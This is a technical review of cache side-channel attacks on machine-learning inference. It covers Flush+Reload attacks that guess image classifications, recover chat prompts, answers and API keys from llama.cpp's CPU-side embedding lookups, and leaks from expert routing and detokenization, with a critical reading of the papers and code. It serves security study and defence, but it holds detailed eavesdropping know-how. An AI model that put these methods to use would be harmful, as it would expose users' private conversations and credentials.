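Recording a graph still exposes the sequence of layers, because host code has to call the functions for each layer in order. An attacker who is already running when the victim starts up could observe the whole sequence. Serving programs may also record several graphs of the same network, for example to handle different numbers of requests at once, which would give the attacker several traces to compare. An attacker who arrives later would have to wait for the program to restart or record a new graph.

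Some programs record a network as several graphs and run ordinary host code between them. If every layer contains such a break, the attacker can still count the layers. The protection depends on what the graphs include and when the attacker starts watching.

The effects of graphs described here are inferences from how the software works. Hong and colleagues used 2018 and 2019 versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow and didn't test recorded graphs, so their experiments can't show how much an attacker could still learn from a current program.

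### Guessing a network's answer from its function calls

The papers discussed so far use function calls to learn a network's architecture. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* (Wang, Hafiz and colleagues, 2022) uses them to guess a network's answers. The victim network sorted photographs into five kinds of flower. The attacker couldn't see the photographs or the answers, but knew the architecture and at least most of the weights.

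The attacker first ran a copy of the network on similar photographs and used Flush+Reload to record how often certain TensorFlow functions appeared in each trace. The functions for biases, merges and convolutions were the most useful. The attacker then trained a classifier to predict the flower from these counts, and could use it to guess the victim's flower from a single trace.

The attacker had to tell daisies from the other four flowers in one version of the task and name the flower in the other. The attack success rate is the share of traces the attacker labeled correctly.

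| Network | Daisy or another flower | Which of the five flowers |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 99.0% | 75.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 77.3% | 51.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| DenseNet169 | 66.6% | 31.4% |
| VGG16 | 70.6% | 37.7% |
| VGG19 | 69.9% | 37.4% |

The daisy results are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many photographs showed each flower. If the numbers were equal, an attacker who always answered "another flower" would be right 80 per cent of the time, and only the result for MobileNet v1 would beat that. The column also makes the attack look slightly better than it is, since it gives the best of four noise-filter settings for each network. The other task is easier to interpret. With equal numbers, guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and the attack did better than that on all six networks.

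It isn't clear why the counts should depend on the photograph. In 2018, Hong and colleagues changed the inputs to a network and recorded which lines of code ran. They found that TensorFlow multiplied matrices in the same way whatever the data, and concluded that they couldn't recover the inputs. Their 2020 attack needs only one trace because the multiplication doesn't vary with the data.

Wang and colleagues describe the two MobileNets as dynamic networks, which adapt their architecture to each input. But the features they mention, such as width and resolution multipliers, are settings that a developer normally chooses in advance. Their results were also above chance on VGG and DenseNet, which they describe as having the same architecture for every input.

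The number of calls is therefore probably constant, and the variation must come from how often the attacker detects them. A long calculation can appear several times in a Flush+Reload trace. If some photographs take the CPU slightly longer than others, they may produce more repeats. Changes in background noise could have the same effect if the researchers recorded all the photographs of one flower together. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

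The researchers used a Dell server with an Intel Xeon E5-2683 v4 processor and mention no GPU. If the signal comes from small differences in calculation time, it should largely disappear from the CPU when a discrete GPU does the calculating, because the host code would queue the same GPU kernels in about the same time whether the input is a daisy or a tulip.

This wouldn't apply to a network that runs different layers for different inputs, such as one that stops early when its confidence score is high enough. Its host code may have to wait for an intermediate result before selecting which layers to launch. The sequence of launches would then depend on the input, and an attacker who could read the sequence would learn something about the input as well as the architecture.

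## How can the embedding lookup reveal a conversation?

The embedding lookup can reveal the words of a conversation, while the order of the host code's calls reveals almost nothing about them. For each token, the program reads one row of the token embedding table, and the row's address identifies the token. If that read passes through the CPU's caches and the attacker shares the model file's pages in memory, Flush+Reload can recover most of an answer and a good part of the question, even when a GPU runs the model's layers. Gao et al. demonstrated such an attack in 2025, as did Adiletta and Sunar.

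### One row for each token

Mathematically, the lookup is a matrix multiplication. The model represents a token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the numbers that the model's layers work on.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, with two numbers for each.

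| Token | One-hot vector | Row of the table |
|---|---|---|
| river | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.8 |
| Lima | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Quito | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| the | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |

For "Lima", the first number of the result is 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.2 for the second. The zeros remove every row except one, so the result is always a copy of the token's row. Programs therefore skip the multiplication and read that row directly.

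Multiplying by the full embedding table would read every row for every token and leave the same cache trace each time. Reading only the token's row avoids nearly all the work, but which address is read then depends on the token.

An attacker who has the model file can calculate these addresses. The row for token number *n* begins at the start of the table plus *n* times the size of one row. In TinyLlama, a small language model, each row is 4 kilobytes, according to *SLAC*, so the row for token 5,000 begins 20,480,000 bytes into the table. A row of that size fills 64 cache lines of the usual length. Unlike an entry in an AES table, a token has these lines to itself, so a hit on any of them identifies it.

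Large rows also make the attack less sensitive to prefetching. In a test by Adiletta and Sunar, one program read a single address in a model file while another, on a neighbouring core, checked for cache hits. The second program found hits mostly near the address rather than exactly at it. When rows are several kilobytes long, a nearby hit usually still falls in the right row.

The answer leaks through the same table as the question, because the model takes each token it generates as input for the next pass. The model does not process the last token this way, so an answer of 50 tokens causes 49 lookups. The last token is often just the marker that ends the answer.

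### Separating the question from the answer

The program has all the tokens of a question at the start and looks them up in one batch. It can't look up the tokens of the answer until the model has produced them, one per pass. If someone asks for the capital of Peru, the attacker sees a handful of hits from the question within a fraction of a millisecond, then a pause, then single hits from the answer at regular intervals.

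Gao and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. At least four hits in a row, less than a millisecond apart, mark the start of a question, and the first longer gap marks the start of the answer. The rule works as long as each pass of the model takes more than a millisecond.

In one recording, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini produced about 100 tokens a second on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card, so the cache hits came about 10 milliseconds apart. The paper's text gives the time per token as 10 microseconds, but that would mean 100,000 tokens a second. A chart in the published version shows 106 hits a second, or 9.4 milliseconds per token.

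The attacker sees the answer's tokens in the right order because the model generates them one at a time. The question's tokens appear out of order because the CPU processes them in parallel and their lookups overlap. From those lookups alone, the attacker can't distinguish "the bank sued the tenant" from "the tenant sued the bank". The attacker may also count a repeated word in the question only once, since the second lookup can happen before the attacker has checked that row again.

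Long prompts keep a little of their order when the program splits them into several batches. Gao and colleagues used batches of 256 tokens, so most of their test prompts fit in one batch.

### Collecting the trace

The attacker in *I Know What You Said* opens the victim's model file to share its pages, then monitors one address for every token in the vocabulary.

On a recent Intel processor, the standard form of Flush+Reload failed completely. While monitoring 32,768 addresses, it recorded about 5.6 million false hits a second, while the victim generated perhaps a hundred tokens in that time. The researchers traced the problem to a prefetcher that detects lists of memory addresses and loads the data they point to. The attacker's list of rows to check was one of these, so the processor kept reloading rows that the attacker had just removed from the cache. Storing the list in a form that the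 prefetcher didn't detect solved the problem.

Two kinds of error remained. Sometimes the attacker missed a lookup, which left a gap in the text, and sometimes it recorded a hit that the victim hadn't caused, which inserted a random token. The beat helps with both. Suppose the model produces a token every 10 milliseconds and the attacker records these hits:

| Time (ms) | Token | Time since the previous hit, in beats |
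|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | – |
| 10 | cat | 1 |
| 20 | sat | 1 |
| 40 | the | 2 |
| 43 | Peru | 0.3 |
| 50 | mat | 0.7 |

The interval of two beats before "the" means that the attacker probably missed a token there, and a reader can guess that it was "on". "Peru" arrived off the beat, so it is probably false. (The paper's text swaps the names of the two errors when it explains this, but the caption of its chart has them right.)

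To use this method, the attacker first has to find the beat in a noisy recording. Gao and colleagues treated the hits as a signal and measured how strongly each frequency was present in it. If the hits occur at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the strength of a frequency *f* depends on the size of the sum

Σ e^(−2πi·f·tₖ)

Each hit adds to the sum an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on when the hit occurred. When *f* matches the beat, all the arrows point the same way, so 80 regular hits add up to a length of 80. The arrows from 80 hits at random times mostly cancel out, typically leaving a length of about 9. In the recording of Phi-3.5-mini, the real hits produced a strong peak at 106 hertz and further peaks at about two, three and four times that frequency. The false hits produced no clear peak. The researchers detected the beat automatically with an algorithm designed to find the pitch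 of speech and music.

### Repairing the text with language models

Timing shows where a token is missing but not which token it was. Gao and colleagues filled the gaps with a language model they had fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. The model receives the recorded tokens, each with its interval in beats, and writes a corrected answer.

The attacker never sends requests to the victim's model, so it can't record training examples there. The researchers instead made artificial recordings from answers that another language model had written. They spaced the tokens at a regular interval with small random variations, deleted some of them and inserted random tokens at random moments. Accuracy stayed high when they set the rate of deletions and insertions anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent.

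A separate fine-tuned model puts the question back in order. Along with the scrambled tokens, it receives the repaired answer, because answers often repeat part of the question. If the answer begins "The tenant sued the bank because", there is little doubt about who sued whom. The researchers trained this model on prompts they shuffled themselves.

Repair models built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and those built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Anyone can download Llama, so an attacker could do the repair offline.

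### How much text the attack recovered

The five victim models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon 3 10B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each ran in llama.cpp with default settings, on a computer with an Intel Core i9-13900K and the RTX 3060. The researchers typed prompts from five public collections as a normal user would, while the attacking program recorded cache activity.

The researchers measured the results in three ways, including character similarity and cosine similarity. Character similarity is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the recovered text into the original. Recovering "Quito" as "Quite" takes one change in five characters and scores 80 per cent. Cosine similarity compares meaning. A language model converts each whole text into a vector, and the score is 100 per cent if the two vectors point in the same direction.

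The attack success rate is the share of texts with a cosine similarity above 77 per cent. The researchers chose that threshold by asking 100 people to judge whether 50 recovered sentences captured the private content of the originals. At a score of 77 per cent, about half the votes were yes.

| Measure | Answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Character similarity | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 98.7% | 98.0% |
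| Attack success rate | 99.1% | 99.9% |

These averages come from the paper's table of results. The abstract swaps the two cosine figures, so it wrongly suggests that the attack recovered the meaning of questions better than the meaning of answers.

The averages also combine very different results for short and long questions. The next table gives the range across the five victim models for each collection of prompts.

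| Collection | Tokens per question | Character similarity, questions | Cosine similarity, questions | Character similarity, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 12–13 | 79.8–91.4% | 97.0–99.0% | 90.9–97.7% |
| UltraChat | 19–21 | 84.3–90.2% | 98.2–99.3% | 88.9–98.9% |
| SIQA | 30–33 | 73.6–75.5% | 96.2–96.9% | 87.7–98.2% |
| ChatGPT-Roles | 48–57 | 65.7–73.9% | 97.6–99.1% | 91.6–99.6% |
| SQuAD2 | 180–209 | 32.2–34.4% | 92.1–94.9% | 89.8–93.2% |

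Long questions are hard to reconstruct because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of tokens. Thirteen different tokens can be arranged in about 6 billion ways, and 180 in about 10³²⁹. Answers don't have this problem, since the timing of the lookups preserves the order of their tokens.

About three-quarters of the test prompts came from NQ-Open and UltraChat, the two collections with the shortest questions. Giving all five collections equal weight lowers the average character similarity for questions from 82.7 to about 70 per cent. For someone who pastes a long document into a local model, the SQuAD2 result is a better guide than the 82.7 per cent average.

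Even on SQuAD2, the attack success rate for questions was between 96.4 and 100 per cent, although only about a third of the text matched character by character. A "success" therefore means that the attacker learned what the question was about, but not necessarily its exact wording. That may be enough to expose a medical problem, but it wouldn't reliably reveal the figures in a contract.

In smaller tests, the attack succeeded every time on two other Intel desktop processors, on Windows 11, and against a victim inside a Docker container, which normally isolates programs from each other. The paper reports no test on an AMD processor.

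### How much comes from the cache and how much from guessing

A language model's fluent output could make a poor recording look better than it is. Gao and colleagues checked for this by removing parts of the attack, using repair models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

For answers, most of the recovered text's accuracy came from the cache, and removing the repair model lowered character similarity by only 10.3 points. Using the model without the timing data lowered it by 12.7 points, which was slightly worse than using no model. Without the timing, the model presumably could not distinguish false tokens from correct ones and changed some of the correct ones.

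For questions, the picture is more mixed.

| What the attacker uses to recover the question | Character similarity | Cosine similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tokens, in the order detected | 29.8% | 66.1% | 29.3% |
| The answer and a repair model | 55.2% | 91.5% | 95.8% |
| Recorded tokens, the answer and a repair model | 76.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% |

A repair model that saw only the answer still succeeded in reconstructing the question 95.8 per cent of the time. The high success rate for questions is therefore weak evidence that the burst of prompt tokens leaks much, because anyone who can read the answer can usually work out the topic. The rise in character similarity from 55.2 to 76.2 per cent is better evidence, because it reflects particular words in the recording that may not appear in the answer. For example, the attack recovered the name "freddy krueger", which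 didn't appear in the artificial training data.

### Monitoring 200 tokens at a time

Adiletta and Sunar attacked models that ran on an Nvidia 2070S graphics card through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs. They suspect that CUDA's unified memory kept a copy of the embedding table where the CPU could cache it. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the leak to a lookup on the CPU. Both attacks need the shared model file, and Weiss and colleagues say both depend on weights held on the CPU.

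Adiletta and Sunar's attacker watches only a chosen list of tokens from the vocabulary, checking their rows one after another in a loop. If the list has five tokens, the loop is fast enough that the attacker rarely misses one, but five tokens reveal very little. A list of a thousand covers much more of the text, but other data may push a row out of the cache before the loop returns to it.

The researchers measured the effect of delay using a small model of 100 million parameters and a list of about 200 tokens. They knew that these tokens would appear in the answer, so a perfect attacker would have caught them all. For each extra 100 microseconds spent processing a hit, for instance by writing it to a file, the attacker missed about another 5 per cent of the tokens. In tests with lists of different lengths, about 200 tokens gave the best balance.

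This limit probably comes from their set-up rather than from embedding lookups in general. Gao and colleagues monitored every token and still recovered most of each answer. They divided the vocabulary among 15 threads, so each thread had a shorter list, and they used a newer processor. Neither team tested which of these differences matters, but Adiletta and Sunar say the best length depends on the model and the machine.

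### Recovering an API key

A short list works best when the secret contains only a few kinds of token. Adiletta and Sunar chose API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services. In their example, a user pastes a key into a request for a script that checks a Bitcoin wallet. The model copies the key into the script and looks up each of the key's tokens in the embedding table again.

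The keys had a common format with 32 random hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. A tokenizer splits such a key into short pieces that rarely occur in normal writing. This makes the key easier to capture than English text, because the attacker can ignore almost all of the vocabulary.

Some of the paper's figures for this attack are calculations. The researchers generated 100,000 random keys, ranked the tokens by how often they occurred, and used another 100,000 keys to measure how much of a key the most common tokens covered. The top 250 covered 86.3 per cent of a key on average, but had only a 1.4 per cent chance of covering a whole key. The top 1,250 had an 83.4 per cent chance. These figures assume that the attacker detects every token on its list, but the timing tests suggest that it can't do this with a list of 1,250.

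The paper also reports complete attacks on Llama models running in llama.cpp. The attacker watched several conversations that contained the same key and changed its list of tokens between them, dropping those it had already found. One conversation was always enough to recover half the key. The table shows how many conversations the attacker needed to recover more.

| Tokens monitored | Conversations for 80% of the key | Conversations for the whole key | Tokens × conversations for the whole key |
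|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 66 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 4 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 200 | 1 | 18 | 3,600 |
| 250 | 1 | 15 | 3,750 |
| 300 | 1 | 12 | 3,600 |
| 350 | 2 | 12 | 4,200 |
| 400 | 2 | 9 | 3,600 |

Adiletta and Sunar summarise these results by saying that the attacker recovers 80 to 90 per cent of a key in a single pass. The table supports the 80 per cent figure for lists of 200 to 300 tokens. With 350 or more tokens, the attacker needed a second conversation to reach 80 per cent, which fits the expected rise in missed hits.

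The last column is the length of the list multiplied by the number of conversations needed for the whole key, and it stays between 3,300 and 4,200. We would expect this if the attacker was working through a fixed set of a few thousand possible tokens, one batch per conversation, until the last piece of the key turned up. The researchers say they compared predicted counts with actual ones, but their table gives only one of the two. These are presumably the actual counts, since the caption describes them as results from complete attacks.

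A partly recovered key isn't yet usable. An attacker who had 80 per cent of the digits and knew where the gaps were would still have to guess about six digits, which have some 17 million possible combinations. An online service that blocks repeated failures would stop this guessing. But a user who asks the model to revise the same script several times gives the attacker more chances to fill the gaps.

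### Recovering ordinary English

For English, Adiletta and Sunar built their list from the most common words in a collection of film scripts. They put questions from the website Quora to Llama 3.1 8B and let the attacker watch each answer once. Lists of 150 to 250 tokens worked best, and the attacker detected up to 40 per cent of the tokens. This measured rate isn't comparable with Gao and colleagues' success rate, which is based on the meaning of a repaired text.

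Detecting 40 per cent of the tokens also reveals much less than 40 per cent of the meaning. A few very common words make up a large part of any English text, so a short list can cover many tokens, but those words are mostly ones like "the", "and" and "to". In "the doctor put her on lithium", the attacker would probably detect "the", "her" and "on" but miss "lithium", the one word the patient would want to keep private.

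Adiletta and Sunar suggest three improvements that they didn't test. They think Prime+Probe or a refinement of it might follow a longer list without missing so many tokens, though the attacker would have to know more about how the cache is organised. An attacker could also change its list during the answer, for instance by watching for capitalised words after a full stop. But it would have to choose the new tokens very quickly, because every 100 microseconds brings a loss of 5 per cent. Finally, a language model could fill the gaps afterwards. Gao and colleagues' results support that idea, but their repair model had far more to work with, because its recording could include rare words as well as common ones.

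## Which deployments keep the embedding table on the CPU?

llama.cpp keeps the token embedding table on the CPU even when the user places every layer on the GPU, and many desktop programs inherit this because they build on llama.cpp. Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, puts the table on the GPU with the rest of the model, and vLLM probably does the same. The papers on embedding attacks disagree about which arrangement is normal.

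### Ten frameworks, with and without a GPU

Gao and colleagues tried their attack on ten programs for running models locally, first with the model on the CPU and then with a GPU. They used the default settings and only 20 texts. The scores are average cosine similarities between the recovered and original texts, in per cent.

| Framework | CPU, answers | CPU, questions | GPU, answers | GPU, questions |
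|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Transformers | 98.0 | 74.5 | Failed | Failed |
| Ollama | 92.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| llama.cpp | 99.5 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT4All | 97.6 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 94.3 |
| LocalAI | 99.1 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| Microsoft BitNet | 96.1 | 76.0 | 98.3 | 74.5 |
| PowerInfer | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Intel IPEX-LLM | 88.6 | 93.8 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
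| koboldcpp | 97.6 | 94.9 | 99.1 | 95.5 |

The attack worked on all ten programs when the model ran on the CPU and on nine when a GPU was in use. It failed on Transformers because that library did the embedding lookup on the GPU, which left no trace in the CPU's caches. Transformers leaked its answers almost completely when it ran on the CPU, so the placement of the lookup explains the difference.

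Twenty texts are enough to show whether the lookups pass through the CPU's caches, since the attacker would otherwise record only noise, but they are too few to rank the programs. The results counted as "worked" also vary. BitNet's questions scored 76.0 and 74.5 per cent on average, slightly below the 77 per cent that Gao and colleagues required for a success in their main experiment.

Using a GPU may have helped the attacker. Across the nine programs, the average score for answers was 96.1 per cent on the CPU and 98.5 per cent with a GPU. When the CPU does the arithmetic, it pulls gigabytes of weights through its caches, which worsens the problem of lost embedding rows that Adiletta and Sunar encountered. But the sample is small, so the difference could have other causes.

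The nine successes aren't independent. Weiss and colleagues point out that Ollama and GPT4All run on llama.cpp, and several of the other programs reuse its code. A single design decision in llama.cpp could therefore explain most of the results in the table.

Intel wrote IPEX-LLM for Intel hardware, but the only graphics card in the test computer came from Nvidia. The "GPU" in its row may therefore be the graphics unit inside the Intel processor, which can share a cache with the CPU cores. If so, the result is weak evidence about discrete GPUs.

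### Three accounts of where the table is

Gao and colleagues assume that the CPU does the embedding lookup, whichever device runs the other layers. They say this is the default in mainstream local frameworks because a lookup takes little computation and a CPU does it well.

Adiletta and Sunar expected the embedding table to be in GPU memory, because the GPU does the computation, so they suspect that CUDA's unified memory is the reason it is on the CPU. With unified memory, a program reserves a single range of addresses that both processors can read and write. The system keeps the data consistent and can move it between CPU and GPU memory, which also lets a GPU program reserve more memory than the card has.

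Weiss and colleagues contradict the first account, saying that when a model fits entirely in GPU memory, the embedding table stays there too, so the leak disappears. They say this is common in local inference. They make the claim while comparing their attack with earlier ones, and offer no measurement to support it.

How many people are exposed to the embedding attack depends on which group is right. If Weiss and colleagues are right, the attack mainly threatens people whose graphics card is too small for their model. If Gao and colleagues are right, a larger card would not reduce the risk.

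### What llama.cpp's code does

llama.cpp's source code is public. Searchfox, a site for searching the source code of the Firefox browser, includes a copy of llama.cpp from October 2025. When the program loads a model, it divides the model into an input layer, which contains the embedding table, a series of repeating layers, and an output layer. The user's setting for the number of GPU layers determines where the repeating layers and the output layer go.

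The code always assigns the input layer to the CPU, regardless of that setting. According to a comment in the code, moving it would bring very little benefit, "so always keep it on the CPU". For a model with 32 repeating layers, the highest useful setting is 33, which covers those layers and the output layer. The embedding table stays on the CPU even if a user enters 33 or 99.

Weiss and colleagues describe this case, in which the model fits entirely on the GPU, but their claim about it is wrong for llama.cpp. The mistake is surprising because llama.cpp is one of the two frameworks they attacked. Their claim is correct for the other, Transformers.

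The code also helps explain why the attacker can share the table's memory. When llama.cpp memory-maps the model file, as it does by default, it uses an ordinary CPU buffer and reads the table's rows directly from the mapped file. It avoids the special main memory that GPU software usually offers, which is locked in place so that the GPU can copy from it quickly. If llama.cpp copied the table into that memory, the copy would be private to the program, and an attacker who opened the model file would be watching a different one. The default settings therefore meet both conditions for the attack, a lookup on the CPU and shared pages.

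Adiletta and Sunar's results can be explained without unified memory. Their complete attacks were on llama.cpp and used Flush+Reload on the model file, which makes sense if the CPU was reading the mapped file itself, as llama.cpp does. If CUDA had copied the table into unified memory, the copy would normally occupy different physical memory from the file, so reading it would not load the file's lines back into the cache.

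Weiss and colleagues accept the unified-memory explanation and conclude that the attack needs an unusual CUDA configuration. If the cause is instead llama.cpp's ordinary placement of the embedding table on the CPU, the attack applies more widely than either paper suggests.

### Models that use one table twice

Some models use the same table for input and output. To produce output, the model multiplies its final hidden state by the whole table to score every token in the vocabulary. Unlike the input lookup, this step reads every row each time, so the addresses it reads don't reveal the token.

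llama.cpp treats these as two tables. With a GPU, it loads one copy for the output layer on the card and keeps the original on the CPU for the lookup. Someone who checks the GPU's memory and finds the embedding table there could wrongly conclude that the lookup has moved too.

Users can override the placement of any table by giving its name. The code checks for an override after the usual assignment, so a user could send the embedding table to the GPU despite the word "always" in the comment. The CPU would then read the table once to copy it to the GPU, in an order that doesn't depend on any conversation. If the model uses one table for both purposes, this change shouldn't use more GPU memory, because the code reuses the copy already on the GPU. None of the three papers reports testing the attack against this arrangement.

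### Has the placement changed since?

The embedding rule appears to have remained in place after at least one later change to how llama.cpp places layers. In December 2025, *llama* (2025), by the developer JohannesGaessler, changed the order in which layers move to the GPU. The output layer now moves first, whereas it previously moved last, after the repeating layers.

Suppose a model has 32 repeating layers and the user places 24 layers on the GPU. The old rule put the last 24 repeating layers on the GPU and left the first eight and the output layer on the CPU. The new rule puts the output layer and the last 23 repeating layers on the GPU and leaves the first nine on the CPU. The change has little effect on the attack, which targets the input layer.

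*Model Loading*, an online guide to the code updated in April 2026, quotes the same comment about always keeping the input layer on the CPU. This is weak evidence because, according to a warning on the site, an AI wrote the content and it may contain errors. However, the comment appears beside a formula that matches the December change, which suggests that the guide draws on the newer code. According to the guide, llama.cpp now chooses the number of GPU layers automatically, based on the available memory. That makes it easier to run a model on a GPU without knowing which parts remain on the CPU.

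### The memory that the table would occupy

The developers' choice is easy to understand from the size of the table. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and each row of its embedding table contains 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, the table takes up

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 = 1,050,673,152 bytes

or about 1.05 gigabytes. That is roughly a twelfth of the memory on the RTX 3060 that Gao and colleagues used.

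For each token, the program reads one 8,192-byte row of the embedding table. At 100 tokens a second, that is about 0.8 megabytes a second, which any CPU can easily handle. The rest of the model is about 15 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of it for every token. A gigabyte of fast GPU memory is therefore much better used for other layers than for the embedding table.

People with small graphics cards usually run compressed models, which take less memory. At 4.5 bits per number, which is typical for such models, the table shrinks to about 0.3 gigabytes. Each row then takes up 2,304 bytes, or 36 cache lines of 64 bytes, so the attacker still has many lines to choose from.

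Moving the table to the GPU would therefore take between 0.3 and 1.05 gigabytes of GPU memory for this model. Removing the leak is worth that much memory on a large card with room to spare. If the model already fills the card, one or more other layers would have to move to the CPU, which would slow the model's answers.

### vLLM and other servers

vLLM wasn't among the ten frameworks in Gao and colleagues' test. Like Transformers, it builds on the PyTorch framework, and it ordinarily loads the whole model into GPU memory, including the embedding table. The GPU then looks up the rows, and the embedding attack should fail for the same reason that it failed on Transformers. This is an inference from vLLM's design, since none of the three papers tested it.

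vLLM can also keep part of a model in main memory. In a post on the program's forum, *Running out of memory despite very low `--gpu-memory-utilization`*, a user with a 16-gigabyte graphics card describes asking vLLM to keep up to 100 gigabytes of weights there. The user expected this to be enough for the entire model, but the program still filled the card and stopped with an error. The setting evidently doesn't move everything off the GPU.

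When vLLM stores weights in main memory, the GPU normally still fetches them over the bus and does the arithmetic, so the CPU wouldn't perform the embedding lookup even if a row of the embedding table were among them. vLLM would also normally hold the weights in its own private memory, so an attacker who opened the model file would not share those pages.

The same reasoning should apply to other servers that keep the whole model on the GPU. To be sure, an operator would have to check which processor does the embedding lookup, because it can run on the CPU even when most of the weights are on the GPU.

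### Models split between the CPU and the GPU

When a model is too large for their graphics card, many people leave some of its layers on the CPU. llama.cpp keeps the embedding table on the CPU with or without this split, so the split doesn't create the embedding leak, though it may expose the sizes of the layers left on the CPU.

In a dense model, layers that run on the CPU reveal little about the conversation, because the CPU reads the same weights for every token. They can reveal more in a mixture-of-experts model, where the weights the CPU reads vary from token to token.

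In such a model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small router scores each expert for the current token, and the layer uses only the highest-scoring ones. This saves computation, but the model still has to store every expert. The experts often make up most of the model, so they are the obvious part to leave in main memory when the GPU's memory is too small.

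llama.cpp has a setting that keeps all the experts on the CPU. *llama : add --n-cpu-moe option*, by the developer slaren, added another that keeps only the experts in the first *N* layers there, while the GPU handles the other parts of those layers. The user can raise *N* until the rest of the model fits on the GPU.

llama.cpp stores all the experts of a layer in one large table, one after another. An address within the table therefore identifies the expert, much as an address in the embedding table identifies a token. Experts are also far larger than embedding rows. Using one causes a long run of memory reads, which an attacker can detect more easily than a single lookup. Some models also have a shared expert, which runs for every token and so reveals nothing about the text.

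### What the choice of experts reveals

If a layer has eight experts and uses two for each token, there are 28 possible pairs, so an attacker learns little from one layer. Four such layers have 28⁴ = 614,656 possible combinations, nearly five times the number of tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary.

The choice of experts reveals less than this count suggests. The router uses some combinations more often than others, and two similar words may go to the same experts. The router also works on a vector that already includes information from the surrounding text, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. The attacker would therefore need to learn from examples which text tends to produce which pattern, instead of looking up each combination in a table.

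The best-known attack of this kind is MoEcho, by Ding and colleagues (2025). Weiss and colleagues say it infers a user's prompt and reconstructs the model's response from the pattern of active experts. They describe a CPU version and a GPU version, and both need access that an ordinary program doesn't always have.

The CPU version of the attack requires the attacker to share the memory pages that hold the experts and to run on a core with SMT. Weiss and colleagues do not say that the weights must be on the CPU, which is puzzling because shared pages could reveal the choice of expert through the CPU's caches only if something caused the CPU to load those weights. If the experts were already in GPU memory and the GPU did all the work, the attacker would see no activity in those pages.

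The GPU version of the attack reads performance counters, which record events inside the GPU to help programmers find out why their software is slow. It doesn't use the CPU's caches, so moving the experts onto the GPU wouldn't prevent it. But Weiss and colleagues class the counters as a special resource that standard deployments don't share, so an unprivileged program may not be able to read them.

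In llama.cpp's default set-up, the expert leak gives an attacker little beyond what the embedding lookup already reveals, because the embedding row identifies the exact token and the choice of experts is only a clue to it. The expert leak would matter more in a program that looks up embeddings on the GPU but runs the experts on the CPU, because the embedding lookup would no longer leak the token through the CPU cache.

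### Placement by deployment

The table below shows where each deployment does the lookup and whether researchers have demonstrated a leak. When the lookup runs on the GPU, sharing the model file with the victim does not help an attacker carry out these CPU attacks.

| Deployment | Where the lookup happens | Shared pages | Leak shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp with a GPU, default settings | CPU | Yes, through the model file | Yes, by Gao and colleagues and by Adiletta and Sunar |
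| Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All with a GPU | CPU | Yes | Yes, by Gao and colleagues, on 20 texts |
| llama.cpp with memory mapping turned off | CPU | Only if the system merges identical pages | Not tested in these papers |
| llama.cpp with the table moved to the GPU | GPU | Not relevant | Not tested; the leak should disappear |
| Transformers on the CPU | CPU | Yes | Yes, by Gao and colleagues, mainly for answers |
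| Transformers on a GPU | GPU | Not relevant | No; the attack failed |
| vLLM with the whole model on a GPU | Probably GPU | Not relevant | Not tested in these papers |
| A program that uses CUDA unified memory | Depends on the program | Not normally with the model file | Suspected by Adiletta and Sunar |
| llama.cpp with experts left on the CPU | CPU, along with the experts | Yes, by default | Embedding leak expected; MoEcho shows that shared expert pages can leak |

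## Does text leak when the whole model is on the GPU?

The text of an answer can leak even when the GPU holds the entire model, because the CPU still turns each token number back into text. Weiss and colleagues attacked this step, called detokenization, in September 2026. Their attack often recovers the gist of an answer but rarely its exact wording, and the attacker must share a CPU core with the victim. The CPU also uses lookup tables to process the user's question, but researchers have recovered questions from those tables only when they had administrator control of the machine.

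### From token number to cache set

The decode table has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. In llama.cpp it is a simple array, so a token's number determines where its entry lies. The L1 data caches on the computers that Weiss and colleagues used have 64 sets, and an entry's position within its 4,096-byte memory page determines which set it uses:

set = floor((token number × entry size mod 4,096) / 64)

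Suppose each entry takes up 40 bytes and the table starts at the beginning of a page.

| Token | Distance from the start of the table | Position in its page | Cache set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 40,000 bytes | 3,136 | 49 |
| 1001 | 40,040 bytes | 3,176 | 49 |
| 1002 | 40,080 bytes | 3,216 | 50 |

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3's, about 2,000 tokens share each set. With Phi-3-mini's smaller vocabulary, about 500 do. A single observation therefore can't identify a token the way a hit on a row of the embedding table can.

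The 40-byte figure comes from *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Intel's encrypted virtual machines. An appendix describes the detokenizer leak in llama.cpp without testing it. Weiss and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined the decode table before, so they may not have seen the appendix.

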